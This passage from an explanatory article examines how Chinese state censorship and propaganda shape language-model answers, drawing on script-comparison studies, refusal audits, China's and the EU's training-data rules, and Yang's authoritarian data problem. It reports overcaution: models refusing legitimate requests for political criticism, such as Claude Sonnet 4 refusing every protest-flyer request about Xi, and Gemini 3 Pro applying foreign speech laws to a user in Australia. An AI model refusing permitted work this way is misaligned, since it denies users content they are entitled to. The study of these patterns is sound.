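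The rerun of the language comparison also handled refusals differently. In the paper, refusals went to the judge like any other response and usually lost. In the rerun, the team dropped every question that a model had refused in either language, which removed 23.8% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new percentages are therefore not directly comparable with the old ones. The measure can also miss bias that appears in both languages, because, as the team's *Cross-Model Audit* points out, a model that favors a government in both will show only a small gap between them.

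### One language in two scripts

English and Chinese differ in much more than the politics of their speakers, so Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) compared answers within Chinese. For *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, they sent seven models the same prompts in the simplified characters used in mainland China and in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The wording and grammar were the same, so translation could not explain a difference in the answers.

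Each prompt was "Tell me about" followed by a subject. The sensitive subjects were 582 keywords censored on the Chinese internet, the names of 500 political prisoners and 65 topics the researchers chose. As a control, they used 491 random nouns without political meaning. They ran each prompt ten times because a model's answers vary. In one example, ChatGPT's simplified-character answer about the Uyghurs mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, while its traditional-character answer accused the Chinese government of genocide.

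To compare thousands of such answers, the researchers trained a classifier on articles from Baidu Baike and Chinese-language Wikipedia to tell censored from uncensored text. It correctly separated Chinese state media from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* 91% of the time on news articles it had not been trained on. The researchers also measured how opinionated the answers were, counted refusals, and trained embeddings on the answers to see how closely each subject was associated with positive and negative adjectives. They expected censorship to make answers in simplified characters more neutral.

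The table shows the results for prompts in Chinese. "Yes" means a statistically significant difference in the expected direction, and an asterisk means the random nouns also showed a significant difference.

| Model | Simplified answers less opinionated | Simplified answers more often classed as censored | Weaker associations with opinionated words in simplified | Script with more refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
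| GPT-4o | Yes* | Yes | Yes | Simplified |
| GPT-4o Mini | Yes | No | No | Traditional |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes* | Yes | No | Traditional |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | Yes | No | Simplified |
| Llama 3.2 | No | Yes* | No | No significant difference |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | No | Yes* | Traditional |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | No | Yes* | Traditional* |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that every model shows evidence of censorship bias, but this overstates their results. Excluding refusals and the results marked with an asterisk, five of the seven models show the expected difference on at least one measure, and only GPT-4o shows it on more than one. The marked results could still reflect censorship if the difference is larger for sensitive subjects than for ordinary nouns, but the study does not test this. For the Claude models, the classifier found the opposite of the expected difference,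 labeling almost none of their answers in simplified Chinese as censored but a substantial share of those in traditional Chinese.

The refusals are especially hard to interpret. The researchers counted a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship bias, but the models refused more often in traditional characters (9,835 times, compared with 7,850 in simplified). Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of that difference, and without it the totals are 5,443 and 5,185. Sexual subjects drew the most refusals, so many probably reflect the companies' own safety training rather than anything the Chinese government did.

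### Culture or control?

As with the two encyclopedias, the main objection to both papers is that the differences may reflect people's sincere views rather than censorship. Chinese-language text might also be more positive in general.

The controls rule out general positivity as an explanation fairly well. GPT-3.5 was not consistently more favorable to other countries in Chinese, and the pattern across the 37 countries did not extend to questions about the United States and China. The random nouns serve as the same kind of control in the test of the two scripts, although they also reveal some differences unrelated to sensitive subjects.

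Sincere political opinion is harder to rule out as an explanation. Random nouns cannot control for it, because people in Taipei and Beijing may disagree about the Party even if they agree about furniture. The choice of script also gives a model evidence of where a question probably comes from. The classifier has a related problem because Baidu Baike and Wikipedia have different authors. Only the Llama experiment compares scripted text with other mainland text on similar subjects, and it used a small model with an unusual order of training.

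Outsiders also do not know how much of a commercial model's tuning after pretraining is done in each language. If a company tunes its model mostly in English, the Chinese answers might stay closer to the web text the model was pretrained on. The difference between its Chinese and English answers would then depend on the company's choices as well as the state's.

It is also unclear how much of the slant comes from text the state adds and how much from text it removes. Waight and colleagues describe the two as working together, but they measure only some of the state's direct additions and almost none of its indirect influence on what people write. A chatbot may give a flattering answer about China's legislature because its training data includes scripted articles, because it lacks critical ones, or both.

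## What follows for Chinese AI systems and for rules on training data?

American developers unintentionally train their models on Chinese state text. Chinese developers train on much of the same text, and Chinese law also requires them to restrict what their chatbots say. Both influences should make Chinese models more favorable to the Chinese government than American models are. Waight and colleagues compared Chinese-language answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. DeepSeek-R1's answer was more pro-China for 99% of the prompts.

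In 2026 the team compared nine newer models with one another. *Cross-Model Audit* reports that each model's answers were compared with those of two others on 828 political questions about six countries, in Chinese and in English, and two language models picked the more favorable answer. The team converted these choices into scores with a Bradley-Terry model, which works much like a chess rating. If two contestants have scores *a* and *b*, the odds that the first wins are *e* to the power (*a* − *b*). Each model counted as two contestants, one per language, and comparisons between its own Chinese and English answers put all 18 contestants on one scale. On questions about China, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest score in both languages.

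One of the two judges was a DeepSeek model, and the team left out questions that a model had refused, which hides a common way Chinese chatbots handle sensitive subjects. Still, the first place in English is informative. In the Llama experiment, Chinese state text had a weaker effect on English answers, so a model that got its attitudes from Chinese text alone should be milder in English. Yet a spot check of DeepSeek's English answers found official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". Either the company tuned the model to talk like this, or Chinese text makes up a much larger share of its corpus than of its rivals', but the ranking can't show which.

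### Censored text or compliance with the law?

China regulates chatbots much as it regulates social media, with the state setting the limits and companies enforcing them. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before releasing a service that could influence public opinion.

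In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton tried to find out how much these rules matter. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations each. They drew the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had individually blocked, and events it had censored on social media.

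When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu set refusals aside.

The difference in accuracy was less consistent. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses lacked the key facts of a correct answer, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology. A mistake like this could come from a company's effort to keep its model off the subject, or from training data that contains so little about Liu that the model makes something up.

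To test whether training text explains the refusals, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. If it does, models should refuse more often in Chinese. The models did, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu conclude that training text can't explain all of the difference between Chinese and American models.

Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, such as ones about well-publicized leaders. The Chinese models refused these much less often, which counts against weaker technology or different customers as the main explanation. This result is less helpful for telling whether the refusals come from the law or the training data, because the most sensitive subjects are also the ones most likely to be missing from Chinese text. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the Measures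 took effect and refused least, which suggests that the law may play a part. But that is a single model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins may explain the difference.

Refusals are probably the best evidence of deliberate compliance. A model trained on little text about a subject is more likely to make up an answer than to refuse, and GPT-4o, which was also trained on Chinese web text, did not refuse at all. The study provides good evidence that compliance explains many of the refusals, but it does not show how much of the slant in the answers DeepSeek did give comes from its training text, because it did not measure how favorable the answers were.

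Some censorship happens outside the model. Interviewed by Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Pan described asking DeepSeek about a visit to the Great Wall. When the conversation reached Mao Zedong, the app deleted all of it, including the practical information she wanted. A foreign company that runs its own copy of a Chinese model can avoid this kind of deletion, but its copy still has whatever the model learned in training. According to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026), Chinese models are gaining users around the world, partly because they cost less than American ones.

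### How repression weakens a government's own AI

A government can use censored text to train a loyal chatbot, but the same text is poor training data for software that detects dissent, because people who fear punishment write few of the posts that the software should learn to flag. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". An early version of his paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), called it the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

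The political scientist Henry Farrell describes the experiment behind the argument in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). By Farrell's account, Yang started with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. He scored their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company, which let him approximate the methods real censors use.

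Yang found that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises. In a crisis, people start to say things they had kept to themselves, and the software was trained on few examples of this. Adding more posts from the same censored platform barely helped, because a larger sample reduces random error but still doesn't contain the posts that people were afraid to write.

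Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which covered similar subjects in words that Weibo users avoided, made the software significantly more accurate. Uncensored posts from abroad can therefore make censorship in China more effective.

Researchers and activists differ on how much foreign data can help. Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, cites simulations in which foreign data did not make up for the bias in domestic data. One reason may be that people on Weibo use puns and code words that are rare on Twitter. Both sides could be right if foreign posts improve the software without fully repairing it. Law also advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, because coded language there gives censors examples to learn from.

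Automated censorship can miss newly sensitive topics, but this weakness offers dissidents only limited comfort. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion of "150 years old" surged on Chinese platforms before the authorities suppressed it. No program could have learned in advance that this phrase would become sensitive, but the censors caught up quickly. They still combine AI with human reviewers, who make the final decision in ambiguous cases.

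Yang's experiment may also understate what current AI can do. A censor can now describe a forbidden subject to a language model in a sentence, where older software needed many labeled posts. Models that anyone can download have already been trained on uncensored text in many languages, so the censor may not need to collect foreign posts. This would ease the dilemma, though training on a wide range of text doesn't by itself enable a model to recognize a new code word. And if a government relies on domestic models, its own rules may hinder it, because, as Roberts pointed out to Truex, a model with censorship built in may be worse at recognizing what is politically sensitive.

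In their 2023 essay, Yang and Roberts trace both this effect and the slant in AI built in democracies to data flowing in opposite directions, which makes it hard to address one problem without worsening the other. If democracies closed more of their web to crawlers, they might deprive censors of useful data, but state text would then make up a larger share of what crawlers could still collect.

That shift may already be happening for commercial reasons. Waight and colleagues note that major news organizations such as the *New York Times* are suing to keep their work out of AI training, while state-owned outlets, which face less financial pressure, often leave theirs free to read. A copyright dispute in an American court can therefore unintentionally affect how a chatbot describes the Chinese government.

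### What China and the European Union require

China's rules on training data make this problem worse. The Interim Measures require companies to use lawful data and to prevent illegal output by screening content and retraining models. Technical guidance issued in February 2024 tells developers to reject a source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, a category that includes calls to overthrow the socialist system.

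The state also checks on compliance. After a campaign in 2025, the Cyberspace Administration reported that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and had adopted strict standards for collecting web pages. Developers thus censor training text that censorship has already shaped. Because the law helps determine that text, the law and the text are not entirely separate causes of the slant.

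The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This applies even to models that anyone can download, so it should also cover Chinese developers who offer such models in the EU. The European Commission's template for the summary includes the main datasets and, for text collected from the web, a list of the top 10% of domains by volume. Smaller companies may list fewer domains.

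Such a list could reveal that a developer relied on Baidu Baike or the *People's Daily*. It would miss most of the state text that Waight and colleagues found, because that text was on ordinary websites whose names don't indicate that they carry it. A list of sources also can't show what censors removed or what people never wrote. The Act may make the problem somewhat easier to see, but it does not require a developer to balance its sources.

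A stronger rule could let independent researchers search a company's corpus for known state texts, as the *Nature* team did with CulturaX, and publish separate results for each language. An overall figure would hide the problem in a mostly English corpus, because state text might be a tiny fraction of the total but a large part of the Chinese-language text about politics.

### What researchers recommend, and what it would achieve

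Waight and colleagues ask developers to pay more attention to what enters their training data in each language. This would reveal state text, which developers could then remove before training to reduce its influence. But a strict filter would leave a model with less information about Chinese politics. Although few of the Chinese documents in CulturaX match state text, matches are much more common among documents about politics, and many of the matching documents contain useful facts, such as who holds an office or what a new law says.

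Ordinary cleaning is not enough either. CulturaX still contained the state text after its creators had removed duplicates. Developers could instead cut only the copied passages, or keep the documents but give them less weight in training. Both would preserve more information, but the *Nature* paper tested neither.

Filtering also can't restore missing criticism. In the Llama experiment, even Chinese web pages without state-coordinated text made the model more favorable to the government. A developer would also need to add independent Chinese-language text, which is much scarcer. Removing the influence after training is even harder because, as Waight and colleagues note, it can damage the model's quality.

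A company could remove the difference between its model's Chinese and English answers at lower cost by translating every Chinese question into English before answering, or by tuning the model until the answers agree. Waight and colleagues, who measure this difference, warn that removing it would not remove the state's influence. People who ask in Chinese might get better answers, but outsiders would lose one of their few ways to detect that influence.

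Another option is to warn users. The classifier that Ahmed and colleagues built to recognize censored text could in principle flag suspicious answers. It correctly identified 93% of articles from Chinese state media, but it also labeled 13% of articles from the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition as censored, so false alarms would be common. Its unexpected results for Claude are another reason to test it further on chatbots before anyone relies on it.

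Better training data would probably not solve a related problem described by the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions. For the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers in Australia asked ten models to write material criticizing political leaders, such as flyers and poems. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, and 14% of those about five freer countries, according to Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump.

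Five requests per leader are too few to say much about any one case, but comparing the models is still useful. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused three of the five requests for flyers about Xi, while Gemini 3 Flash refused no political requests. Two models from the same company probably learned from similar web text, so the difference more likely comes from tuning. Gemini 3 Pro also cited criminal or lèse-majesté laws (which forbid insults to a monarch) in nearly all its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia. Removing state propaganda from its training data would not stop it from applying those laws to a user in Australia.

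In *An Export We Don't Want*, the Oversight Board calls for companies to examine these risks more carefully and for independent experts to test models continuously. It also wants more transparency and respect for human-rights standards, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026). Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that these suggestions are less detailed than the recommendations the Board often gives Meta. Outside testing is better suited to refusals, which anyone can count, than to slanted answers, because testers first have to decide what a fair answer would be.

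That decision is the hardest part of any remedy and one reason to look beyond engineering. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang (2024) argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough. He points to "alignment assemblies", in which ordinary citizens deliberate about how AI should behave and developers use the results in training. An assembly could help decide how a chatbot should describe a disputed institution such as China's legislature, a question for which Yang and Roberts's 2021 paper offered no neutral answer. If developers followed its advice, the assembly could reduce the slant in a model's answers, but it would not reveal what is in a corpus.

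It is unclear who should take part in an assembly on Chinese-language answers. By Yang's count, more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so an assembly without them would represent few of the people concerned. But mainland participants would have the same reasons to censor themselves as the people whose posts make up the training data. Americans or Taiwanese could speak more freely, but they would be deciding how a chatbot should talk to people who had no say.
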